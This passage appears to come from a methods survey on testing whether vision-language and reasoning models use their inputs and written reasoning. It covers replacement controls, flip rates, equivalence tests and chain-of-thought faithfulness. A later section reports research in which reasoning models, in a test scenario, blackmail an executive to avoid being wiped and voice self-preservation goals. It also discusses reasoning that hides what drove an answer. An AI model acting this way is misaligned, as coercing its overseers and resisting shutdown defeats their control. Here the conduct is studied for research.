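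The mazes served this purpose for Lu and colleagues, who used the same model, replacements and scoring as on the jigsaw puzzles. Omitting the drawing lowered the score by 48 points on the mazes and by almost nothing on the puzzles. The null result on the puzzles is therefore unlikely to be due to the method.

Viveiros and colleagues had no such task for the latent-token systems, so they built one. They retrained LanteRn on photographs with the relevant region masked and supplied ideal latent tokens computed from that region, which made the tokens the only source of the evidence. Replacing the ideal tokens lowered accuracy from 75% to between 59% and 61%. For a version trained on unmasked photographs, accuracy was 79% with ideal tokens and between 78% and 80% with the same replacements. The test can evidently detect reliance on the tokens when it exists.

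This control shows that a model of this design can learn to depend on latent tokens, but not that the published version would use good ones, because the retrained model is no longer the one under audit. A second control, with puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, shows why the tokens' content also has to be good. The retrained model scored 86% with ideal tokens, 33% with tokens it generated itself, and 30% with tokens from a random other puzzle, compared with 25% for guessing. Replacing only the model's own tokens would therefore have shown almost no effect, even though this model relied heavily on the channel when it held something useful.

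An experimenter can run a control for a zoom tool without retraining the model. They can shrink the photograph shown to the model until the bakery's sign is illegible, while the tool still crops from the full-size file. If replacing the crops still has no effect, either the test is faulty or the model cannot use crops at all. Giving the model a perfect crop of the sign would help to distinguish these two cases.

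### Step 4: choose what to measure

Accuracy answers a practical question, which is whether the channel helps. It is a poor measure of whether the channel has any influence, because gains and losses cancel. Let $b$ be the number of questions that turn from right to wrong after the replacement, $c$ the number that turn from wrong to right, and $N$ the total. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c - b}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{N}$$

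The word "flips" comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which compared language models with compressed copies that store their numbers less precisely. Singh later collected 1,707 such comparisons from public records. In 145 of them the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right, so about a third of the results changed.

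Agreement with the original answer catches these flips, but it should be compared with a baseline, which is how often the answer stays the same when the model redraws its picture from new noise. In the mazes, ThinkMorph kept its answer 61.2% of the time after a redraw and 16.8% of the time with no picture. On MMVP, the figures were 98.3% and 97.0%. An agreement of 61% is therefore ordinary variation in the mazes but would be far below the baseline on MMVP.

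A forced-answer readout is more sensitive than either. The experimenter stops the trace, inserts the marker that opens an answer, and reads the probability of each option. Wang and colleagues used this readout to measure the correct option's lead. The lead can show a shift too small to change the answer, and it doesn't depend on which word happens to be sampled. However, the readout misses any effect that comes through later reasoning.

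The lead also cannot exceed 1, so a useful channel can appear to have almost no effect when the lead is already close to 1. With only two options, the lead is $\tanh(d/2)$, where $d$ is the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for them. Evidence that raises $d$ from 0 to 2 raises the lead from 0 to 0.76, but equally strong evidence that raises $d$ from 4 to 6 raises it only from 0.96 to 0.995. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends logit differences or log probabilities because ordinary probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere.

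Wang and colleagues accounted for saturation by separating the zooms that began with a lead above 0.95. These made up 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's zooms, and in them the content of the crop had almost no effect on average. In the other zooms the effect was very large (0.55), though the average over all zooms was only 0.198. Saturation explains much less about DeepEyes, where the effect was only 0.10 even when the lead could still grow.

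A saturated model may still be using the channel. A lead of 0.97 can rise by at most 0.03 but can fall by nearly 2, so a crop that contradicts the answer can reveal an influence that a helpful crop cannot. If the bakery model already strongly favors 18:00 and a crop showing 16:00 changes its answer, then its answer depends on the crops.

### Step 5: measure the noise, then test the difference

The first run to add is a control in which nothing changes. It is needed even if the model always chooses its most probable word. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ slightly. The same model can then give different answers depending on the hardware or on which other requests it processes at the same time. For reasoning models, the paper cites accuracy differences of up to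 9% from such causes alone.

Deliberate randomness adds more variation. Wang and colleagues ran their wrong-crop test on Qwen3-VL-4B three times and got accuracies of 38.2%, 46.1% and 42.9%. Mini-o3 averaged 85.1% over four runs with its real tools. Using that average would roughly halve its 5.5-point gain from having tools, if the single score without tools was typical.

The unmodified rerun should start from the same point in the trace as the modified one. If the experimenter replaces a crop and lets the model continue, the comparison run should keep the real crop and continue from there. Regenerating the whole trace would add variation from the earlier steps and make the replacement's effect look smaller than it is.

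Now suppose a test on the 191 V\* questions finds that blanking the crops turns 6 answers from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 4/191, or 2.1 points. McNemar's test uses only the 8 questions whose result changed. If the replacement made no difference to accuracy, each of the 8 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2, in either direction, is

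$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{8}{6} + \binom{8}{7} + \binom{8}{8}}{2^8} = 2 \times \frac{28 + 8 + 1}{256} \approx 0.29$$

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version, which would give 0.14 here. This is valid if the experimenter decided beforehand to look only for a fall. With so few changed answers, the exact calculation is better than the usual approximation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact calculation whenever fewer than 25 results change.

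A p-value of 0.29 is not good evidence of an effect, but it is not evidence that there is no effect either. With only 8 changed answers, the test had little chance of detecting one. Even a 7 to 1 split would give a p-value of 0.07, so only an 8 to 0 split would have met the usual threshold of 0.05.

To support a claim of no effect, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. This starts with a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, chosen before seeing the results. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a fall larger than the margin and a rise larger than the margin. In practice this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. The standard error of the change in accuracy is

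$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b - c)^2}{N}} = \frac{1}{191}\sqrt{8 - \frac{16}{191}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

The interval runs 1.645 standard errors either side of −2.1, from about −4.5 to +0.3 points, though this is rough because only 8 answers changed. The result passes a margin of 5 points but fails a margin of 2. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin the data support instead of choosing one, and here that is about 4.5 points. A fair summary is that blanking the crops changes accuracy by less than 4.5 points, which is a much weaker claim than "the model ignores its crops".

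The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate and the margin. Singh gives the formula

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $p_d$ is the flip rate and $m$ the margin. For the example's flip rate of 4.2% and a margin of 2 points, this comes to 648 questions, supposedly enough for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. In fact the formula is too optimistic. A result can miss the margin on either side, which reduces the chance to about 60%, and a true 80% requires 1.282 in place of 0.842, or about 900 questions. V\* has 191. On a set of that size, a margin of 2 points is within reach if two answers flip each way, but not if three do.

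Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as its original and found none that declared a margin in advance. Viveiros and colleagues did test their results, and counted a system as relying on its latent tokens only if it did significantly better with them than with every replacement. None of their 18 combinations of model and question set passed. Because the test is strict, failing it is only weak evidence that a system doesn't rely on its latent tokens, especially on V\*. The test also favours a null result because one replacement that keeps accuracy level is enough to fail a system, and the best of four noisy scores tends to be raised by chance. The large question set, with 3,000 items, supports their conclusion much better than V\* does.

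Even if accuracy is equivalent, an unmodified rerun helps show whether the blank crops caused the 8 flipped answers. If restoring the real crops and continuing also flips about 8 answers, the blank crops had no visible additional effect. If it flips none, the crops probably influenced most of those 8 answers, regardless of average accuracy.

### Checklist for a claim that a model ignores a channel

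- **Replacement:** at least one substitute looked like ordinary input, and the researchers checked that it did not contain the evidence.
- **Original content:** the channel held useful evidence before they replaced it.
- **Positive control:** the same replacement and readout produced a clear effect on a task that needs the channel.
- **Dose:** any ranking of channels compares corruptions of the same kind and similar strength.
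- **Readout:** the paper reports flips in both directions, and treats saturated cases separately.
- **Noise:** it gives the flip rate for unmodified reruns from the same point.
- **Equivalence:** the confidence interval lies inside a margin that the researchers set in advance.
- **Scope:** the claim states which other sources of the same information the model still had.

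## Testing the inputs: question text against image

Researchers first found models ignoring an input channel in visual question answering, where a model receives a photograph and a question about it. In the early datasets, the wording of a question often suggested its likely answer. Questions beginning "How many" usually had the answer "two", so a model could score well on them without using the picture. Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, tried to fix this by pairing each picture with a similar one for which the same question has a different answer. For example, if the question is whether a bakery is open, and it is open in one photograph and closed in the other, a model that uses only the wording gives the same answer twice and gets at most one right. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, became the standard test of whether models use the image.

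### Shuffling the pictures

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, proposed a simple measure. Give each question a picture drawn at random from the rest of the test set, and record how far accuracy falls:

$$P_{\text{image}} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the right pictures} - \text{accuracy with shuffled pictures}}{Z}$$

Shuffling the questions instead gives the score for text. $Z$ is the model's normal accuracy when comparing models on one task, and the room for improvement over always giving the most common answer when comparing tasks.

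LXMERT, an early model for images and text, had an accuracy of 69.0% on VQA v2, which fell to 36.5% with shuffled images and 27.4% with shuffled questions. Dividing each loss by 69.0 gives a score of 47% for the image and 60% for the question. Always giving the most common answer would have been 31.4% accurate, only about five points below LXMERT's accuracy with the right questions and shuffled images.

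The measure also revealed guessing on VQA-CP, a dataset designed to prevent it by rearranging the questions so that the common answers in training differ from those in the test. The leading method, CSS, scored 83.1% on yes/no questions with the right pictures and 82.5% with shuffled ones. CSS adds artificial training examples, which had evened out the answers. For instance, questions beginning with "has" were all answered "no" in the original training set but had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers after the additions. When Gat and colleagues gave an older method the rebalanced answers without changing the pictures or questions, its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost matching CSS.

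The score depends on the model answering correctly with the original image. If a model misreads the bakery's sign and gives the wrong closing time, changing the image cannot lower its accuracy on that question. The question then adds nothing to the image's score, even though the model got its answer from the image.

### Dividing the credit among words and patches

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, avoid this problem by measuring the model's output probability, whether or not the answer is correct. They compute a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every word token and every patch of the image, with a mask marker standing in for absent words and black squares for absent patches. The number of possible subsets doubles with each token, so they sample $2p + 1$ subsets for $p$ tokens. The text's share is then

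$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

and the image has the rest.

Suppose two words have values of +0.30 and +0.10, and two patches have +0.20 and −0.20. The patches cancel out, but their absolute values add up to 0.40, the same as the words', so text and image each get 50%. The measure uses absolute values because a patch that lowers the answer's probability still has an effect. However, the percentages show only each channel's share of the total, so values a hundred times smaller would also give 50%, even though neither channel would then matter much.

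A later study of models that generate text, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), computed these shares for each generated token and averaged them. On VQA, the text share was 85% to 97% in the four models tested. It fell by 1 to 30 points when the models explained their answers, and fell more when the explanation came before the answer than after it. A model can therefore use the image more to explain an answer than to choose it, so visual detail in an explanation is weak evidence that the model relied on the image to choose its answer.

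The high text shares should be interpreted with some caution. LXMERT's was only 51.5% on VQA, but it is a classifier whose only text input is the question. The newer models also receive instructions on how to respond, and masking those may disrupt the output regardless of the image. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, have 7 billion parameters each, and answered only 100 questions per dataset.

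### Measuring what needs both

EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive projection, separates out the part of a model's output that needs both text and image, which Shapley values do not show. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, run the model on every pairing of $N$ texts with $N$ pictures, including the mismatched ones, and replace its score for each original pair by

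$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

The first term is the text's average score over all images, the second is the image's average score over all texts, and the third is the overall average. Hessel and Lee prove that $\hat f$ is the closest approximation to $f$, by squared error, among functions that add a text score to an image score. If accuracy falls when $\hat f$ replaces $f$, the model was using interactions between text and image to get answers right.

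Suppose there are two bakeries with opposite seasonal hours, and positive scores favour 18:00 over 16:00:

| | Sign A: 18:00 in summer, 16:00 in winter | Sign B: 16:00 in summer, 18:00 in winter | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When does it close in summer?" | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| "When does it close in winter?" | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Column average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model answers all four correctly. Every average is zero, so EMAP gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 in each cell. The additive version therefore scores the two times equally, and guessing between them gives 50% accuracy.

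Now suppose the four scores were +3 and +1 in the top row and −1 and −3 in the bottom row. The row averages are +2 and −2, the column averages are +1 and −1, and adding them reproduces every score exactly. EMAP finds no loss, although changing the picture moves each score by 2. A small loss therefore shows only that the model does not need to combine the image with the text, and the model may still use the image.

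On VQA v2, LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5% under EMAP, and on GQA from 60.3% to 41.0%. But on six of seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging a poster's intent, the best models lost almost nothing. On one of these, a model capable of combining text and image scored 80.9%, and its EMAP version scored 80.7%. Combining text and image therefore can't explain the model's advantage over a simple additive model, which scored 76.1%.

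EMAP takes a lot of compute, since 500 examples require 250,000 runs. It also works better for models that score a fixed list of answers than for multiple choice, because a picture's average score for option B is meaningless if B is "18:00" in one question and "a dog" in another.

Applied to one model on VQA v2, the three measures give different impressions:

| Measure | Result for LXMERT | What it indicates |
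|---|---|---|
| Perceptual score | 47% image, 60% question | Accuracy depends on both, and rather more on the question |
| MM-SHAP | 51.5% text | Words and patches move the output about equally |
| EMAP | 70.3% falls to 40.5% | Many correct answers need the two together |

How much the model relies on text rather than the image also changes with the task. When LXMERT judged whether a caption fitted a picture, its text share was 35.5% for captions that fitted and 62.8% for captions that did not. A statement that a model "relies on text" should include the task and the measure.

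### Questions that need no image

Newer benchmarks still allow guessing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The share they kept ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones near the top.

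These ratios don't correct for chance. With four options, a model that scores 80% with the image and 60% without it keeps 75% of its accuracy, but it would keep 31% if it guessed at random without the image. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the share it keeps to 35/55, or 64%.

In a further experiment, whose result is harder to explain by chance, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. Without access to the X-rays, it outscored every leading model they tested on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording and structure of the questions.

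A model's accuracy without the image also depends on what it is told. Models did markedly worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when given the same question without comment. Without that warning, they often described an image that did not exist. Benchmark designers who try to remove questions answerable without the image by asking a model to guess will therefore miss some.

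These results are stronger evidence about the benchmarks than about what the models do when they have the image. A model that can infer an answer from the question's wording may still read it from the image, in which case the two channels are redundant.

### Blurring the part that matters

A more targeted test blurs only the region that the question is about. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used one program to find that region and another to outline it, then measured how far blurring it moved the model's next-word probabilities. Across six models and three sets of questions, the probabilities hardly moved in 40% to 97% of cases. Blurring the whole image had a much larger effect. In a comparison on 200 examples with Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% were insensitive to blurring the region and 6% to blurring the whole image.

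Zhang argues that the output of the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the picture into vectors, reflects the change to the picture, but the language part doesn't use it. On 83 insensitive examples, a simple classifier reading the encoder's output could tell blurred pictures from clean ones 72–79% of the time, while the model's top word changed in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of more than 65 points, but this difference has no clear meaning because random guessing would already score 50% on the classifier's task. The examples were also ones where Qwen3-VL-8B's output had barely changed, so we should expect few changed answers, at least for that model.

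More importantly, a model may detect that an image is blurred and still be able to answer from it. A blurred bus at a bus stop is still recognisable, and even if it weren't, the surroundings might be enough to identify it. Zhang's error rates at least partly fit this reading. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% wrong among the fifth of examples least sensitive to the blur and none wrong among the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP the order was reversed, with 15% wrong among the least sensitive examples and 25% among the most sensitive. Most answers in the least sensitive group were correct on both benchmarks. The test would be more convincing if a separate reader had been unable to answer the questions from the blurred pictures.

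### When picture and text disagree

Conflict tests avoid some of these problems by making the two channels support different answers. Several studies found that models tend to follow the text, which Deng and colleagues (2025) called "blind faith in text". Other studies found that they tend to follow the image. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) offers an explanation for both findings.

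One study paired each of 2,765 questions with a picture supporting one answer and a passage supporting another. It blurred the picture at six levels and replaced random words in the passage at six levels, giving 36 combinations. In four open models, preference shifted smoothly towards whichever source was clearer. With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B tended to favour the image on scanned documents and the text on real-world scenes. Mild blur was enough to make it favour the text on scanned documents too, where the answer is often in small print.

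Barua and colleagues also measured each model's preference with the passage alone, the picture alone, and neither. From these they predicted its preference with both:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the text's answer over the picture's, $\pi_0$ is the model's preference before it gets either source, and $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the shifts that the passage and the picture each produce alone. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the same for all examples in a dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the passage is strong ($e_T = +4$) and the picture weaker ($e_V = -2$), with weights of 0.5 and 0.8 and no prior preference. Then $s = 2.0 - 1.6 = +0.4$, so the model favors the text's answer even though it weights visual evidence more heavily.

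*Which Source Wins?* (2026) fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source and tested them on new questions with both degraded. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that always follows the more confident source explained only 45–61%, so the models seem to blend the two. Adding a term for interaction between passage and picture made almost no difference. Much of what looked like a preference for text may therefore be a difference in how clear the two sources were. Comparisons of text with crops have the same problem of unequal doses. The paper also notes that presenting the same problem as text and as an image tests how well a model handles each format, but doesn't show which source it follows when the two conflict.

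Models can favor text over images even when both are clear. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a test in which six models received one instruction as text and a contradictory one written inside an image. The models nearly always followed either instruction when it was given alone, which serves as a positive control. Given both, they followed the text more often, by a factor of 2 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 in Kimi-K2.6. This preference may not extend to evidence, since a model may have learned to describe writing in a picture rather than obey it, yet still trust the picture about when a bakery closes.

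The model's stored knowledge from training is a third source, and it can conflict with both the text and the image. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models information that contradicted this knowledge. The models tended to accept the new information about things named in text, but to rely on stored knowledge about things shown in pictures. An experimenter who sees a model reject the picture's answer should therefore check whether it was following the text or its stored knowledge. Barua and colleagues' $\pi_0$ provides this check for the question alone, but recognising something in a picture can also bring up knowledge that the question does not. Misleading hints are another source of conflict. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) found that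 such hints sway answers even when the whole problem is inside the picture.

### When written reasoning helps with pictures

Most of these tests measure only the answer, but current models usually reason in writing first, which adds text to the context. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on 12 kinds of visual task. It compared answering directly with reasoning first for the 14 models that were not specially trained to reason.

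| Task | Average change from reasoning first |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1% |
| Questions about several images | +4.9% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Questions needing outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Locating an object | −4.6% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |

Reasoning helped where a model could describe what it saw in words and then work from the description. Given several images, for example, models tended to describe each one and reason from the descriptions. Reasoning hurt where the answer had to come from the picture itself, as in counting a crowd, where a description helps little. On logic and algorithm puzzles, reasoning tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) also reports harm on spatial tasks.

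Training a model to reason increases the benefit in some models and reduces it in others. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used versions of the same mathematics problems that moved information step by step from the text into the diagram. They measured the net gain from reasoning as the share of wrong first answers it corrected minus the share of right ones it overturned. For the Qwen3-VL models trained to reason, this gain was largest when the text held most of the information and shrank as more of it moved into the diagram. InternVL3.5's reasoning models gained slightly more on the versions that relied on the diagram.

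Jin and colleagues also cut each reasoning trace into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model questioned its logic and where it questioned its reading of the picture. Doubts about logic rose and peaked midway, while doubts about the picture declined steadily. When the researchers covered crucial parts of the pictures with mosaics, the models expressed more doubt of both kinds but still seldom declined to answer. The models' attention to the image also fell as the text grew longer. These findings don't establish that the picture stopped mattering, because a model may have already copied what it needed into its text, as in a relay. Comparing reasoning with no reasoning also doesn't separate a content effect from a presence effect.

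### An input image used, a later image ignored

A model can pass every test of whether it uses its input image and still ignore the images that appear later in its trace. Suppose a model that can zoom in on a photograph gets the bakery's closing time right, but fails when an experimenter swaps the photograph before the run. It may have read the sign in the crop, or in the full photograph before it zoomed. The swap cannot distinguish these two cases, because the tool cuts the crop from the photograph, so changing the photograph also changes the crop.

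DeepEyes's accuracy on V\* hardly changed when it lost its zoom tool or received only wrong crops, so it presumably found most of the details it needed in the original photograph. Shuffling the photographs would probably have lowered its accuracy sharply and given the image a high perceptual score, but that score would not have measured the effect of the crops. To measure the effects of the photograph and the crop separately, an experimenter has to replace the crop while keeping the photograph, and then blank the photograph while keeping the real crop.

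## Testing the written reasoning

Written reasoning is harder to hold fixed than an image crop. An experimenter can replace a crop with a black rectangle and keep it black until the model answers, but the model can write a deleted sentence again, or notice a false one and correct it. Researchers first tested written reasoning with edits from a person or a second model. Newer methods have the model under test write the replacement text.

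### Four edits to the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four edits to the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model, which wrote roughly four sentences before each answer. They illustrate the edits with the question of what 5! equals, where the unedited reasoning reaches the correct answer, 120.

| Edit | Text before the answer | Answer | What it tests |
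|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Only the first line, 5! = 1×2×3×4×5 | 50 | Whether the rest of the text matters |
| Planted error | The second line changed to give 100 | 100 | Whether the answer follows a false step |
| Paraphrase | "Times" in place of each × | 120 | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
| Filler | Rows of dots | 100 | Whether extra tokens help by themselves |

In their truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked the model for an answer, and counted how often it matched the answer given after the full reasoning. They summarised the results as the area above the curve of matches, which would be 0 if truncation never changed the answer. The area was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. The reasoning changed more than 60% of answers on AQuA and less than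 10% on ARC Easy.

To plant an error, a second model rewrote one sentence and the first model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original text multiplies the two figures to get 7.2%. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Across the eight question sets, this test ranked the tasks in almost the same order as truncation did.

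Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the opening sentences of the reasoning, because the last sentences almost always state the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the choice of words probably did not contain hidden useful information. Giving the model dots in place of written reasoning did not raise accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning.

On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the model depended on its written reasoning even though the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. The truncation score was 0.26, the second highest of the eight tasks.

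### What a planted sentence leaves open

When a planted error doesn't change a model's answer, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the error and corrected it. Suppose an experimenter inserts "the sign says 16:00" and the bakery model writes "wait, that is an 8" before answering 18:00. The model had to read the false sentence to correct it, but an experimenter who counted only final answers couldn't distinguish it from a model that never used its text. Asking for the answer immediately after the edit prevents the correction, with the usual limitation that it misses effects that come through later sentences.

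A planted sentence may also fit badly with what comes before it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Reasoning models sometimes respond with blackmail. The experimenters inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand, took some from other traces, and got the rest by having the model continue repeatedly from the same point and keeping continuations with the intended meaning.

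Handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences resampled from the model at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. A model processes the same words the same way whoever wrote them, so the difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the surrounding reasoning. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular plan, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere.

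However, resampled sentences do not always have more effect than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues also compared the text just before and after each insertion. In the blackmail traces, the model carried on as though nothing had changed after 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones. On mathematics problems, it did so after 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. They suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context, which would make handwritten edits more useful for testing calculations than decisions.

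### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use resampling to measure how much a single sentence $S_i$ matters:

1. Keep the text up to and including $S_i$, let the model finish 100 times, and record the answers $A_{S_i}$.
2. Remove $S_i$ as well and let the model finish another 100 times. Each run now starts with a new sentence $T_i$ and ends in an answer $A'_{S_i}$.
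3. Keep only the runs in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, as judged by a program that compares sentences.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of answers are:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

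Bogdan and colleagues applied this to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. Plans, doubts and changes of direction had the largest effects. When they used a forced-answer readout on the same traces, calculations had the largest effects instead. The readout registers a result when it appears in the trace. But removing a calculation changes little if the plan already makes it inevitable, because the model does it again.

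In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, from five digits at four bits each, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually gives 419,430 and the correct answer, 19. Accuracy under resampling falls over sentences 6 to 12 and rises sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an answer at that point does not reveal this rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

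The method takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so 100 runs from each sentence means about 14,400 completions per trace. The method also checks only the sentence that immediately replaces $S_i$, so it may miss cases where the model expresses the same idea a few lines later.

Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea each time it returns, and call the number of removals this takes the idea's resilience. They then compare answers only from runs in which the idea never comes back. They tested 20 blackmail traces from each of four models. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four removals, and removing them hardly changed the outcome, while sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

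The large effect of planning sentences is partly a result of the method, which keeps only runs that never return to the idea of threatening the executive. Such runs are unlikely to end in blackmail. This bias does not explain the small effect of self-preservation sentences. But a drive for self-preservation could influence the model's hidden states without appearing in the text, and Macar and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out.

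### How early the answer settles

Many models have an answer before they write anything, although long traces suggest a gradual search for one. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested 18 vision-language models, which take both images and text. Twelve had ordinary training to follow instructions, and six were trained to reason at length. The models wrote up to five reasoning steps on each problem. After each step, the experimenters forced an answer and scored the most probable option as right or wrong.

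The probability of the correct option rose over the steps in traces that ended correctly and fell in those that ended incorrectly. Some separation is unavoidable when traces are sorted by their final answers, but the two groups began to separate in the first steps. On mathematics problems with diagrams, the reasoning-trained models became steadily more accurate with more text, while the others changed little. On ScienceQA, an easier set of science questions, accuracy was high from the start and stayed nearly flat in most models.

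Written out, their net gain compares the answer before reasoning with the answer after it:

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers that became right}}{\text{all wrong first answers}} - \frac{\text{right first answers that became wrong}}{\text{all right first answers}}$$

The reasoning-trained models generally had larger net gains. The counts for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B show where the difference came from:

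| Version and problem format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, full text and diagram | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 | 0.48 |
| Thinking, full text and diagram | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 | 0.56 |
| Instruct, everything in the image | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 | 0.21 |
| Thinking, everything in the image | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 | 0.35 |

With the full text, the two versions corrected almost the same share of their wrong answers, 59% and 60%. Thinking had the higher net gain because it overturned fewer right answers. It also started at 29% accuracy, compared with 62% for Instruct, and finished lower, at 70% compared with 78%. A model trained to reason at length may be bad at answering without doing so. Its first answers would then be poor guesses that the test forced it to make, and the net gain would measure how much it depends on its text more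 than how well it finds its own mistakes.

In a follow-up without the limit on steps, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues recorded the step at which each model settled on its final answer. For Instruct's correct answers, the median was step 0, before it had written anything. Thinking's median was step 6 for correct answers and step 1 for wrong ones, so its errors tended to be early judgments that it never revised. Text written after a model has settled can still matter, as Scalena and colleagues found when they altered the numbers in that text.

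### When the model needs the text

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before producing its next word. If the model writes down an intermediate result, its next pass can start from that result. A long calculation can therefore be impossible without written steps, while the model can do a short one in a single pass without needing to write any.

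Lanham and colleagues tested this with sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Reasoning changed the answer more often when the sums were harder, and less often when the model was larger. On seven of their eight ordinary question sets, reasoning also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. So whether written reasoning is necessary depends on both the problem and the model, and a result from one model may not hold for its more capable successor.

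On easier questions, the written reasoning may follow a decision the model has already made. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. The prompts contained no misleading hint, so something other than the comparison itself must have favored one answer. The written reasoning could still have helped to produce that answer. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the argument and see whether the answer changed.

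### Influence that the text does not name

Many researchers treat written reasoning as after-the-fact justification if a hint in the prompt changed the answer and the reasoning never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that such reasoning may be incomplete and still help produce the answer. They replaced the reasoning with a single ellipsis and left the hint in the prompt. In many of their tests on small models, more than 20% of the answers then changed, and as many as 72% changed in tests on larger models. In those cases, the hint alone was not enough to produce the original answer.

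Their automatic judge missed many mentions, so they repeated the ellipsis test using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusion.

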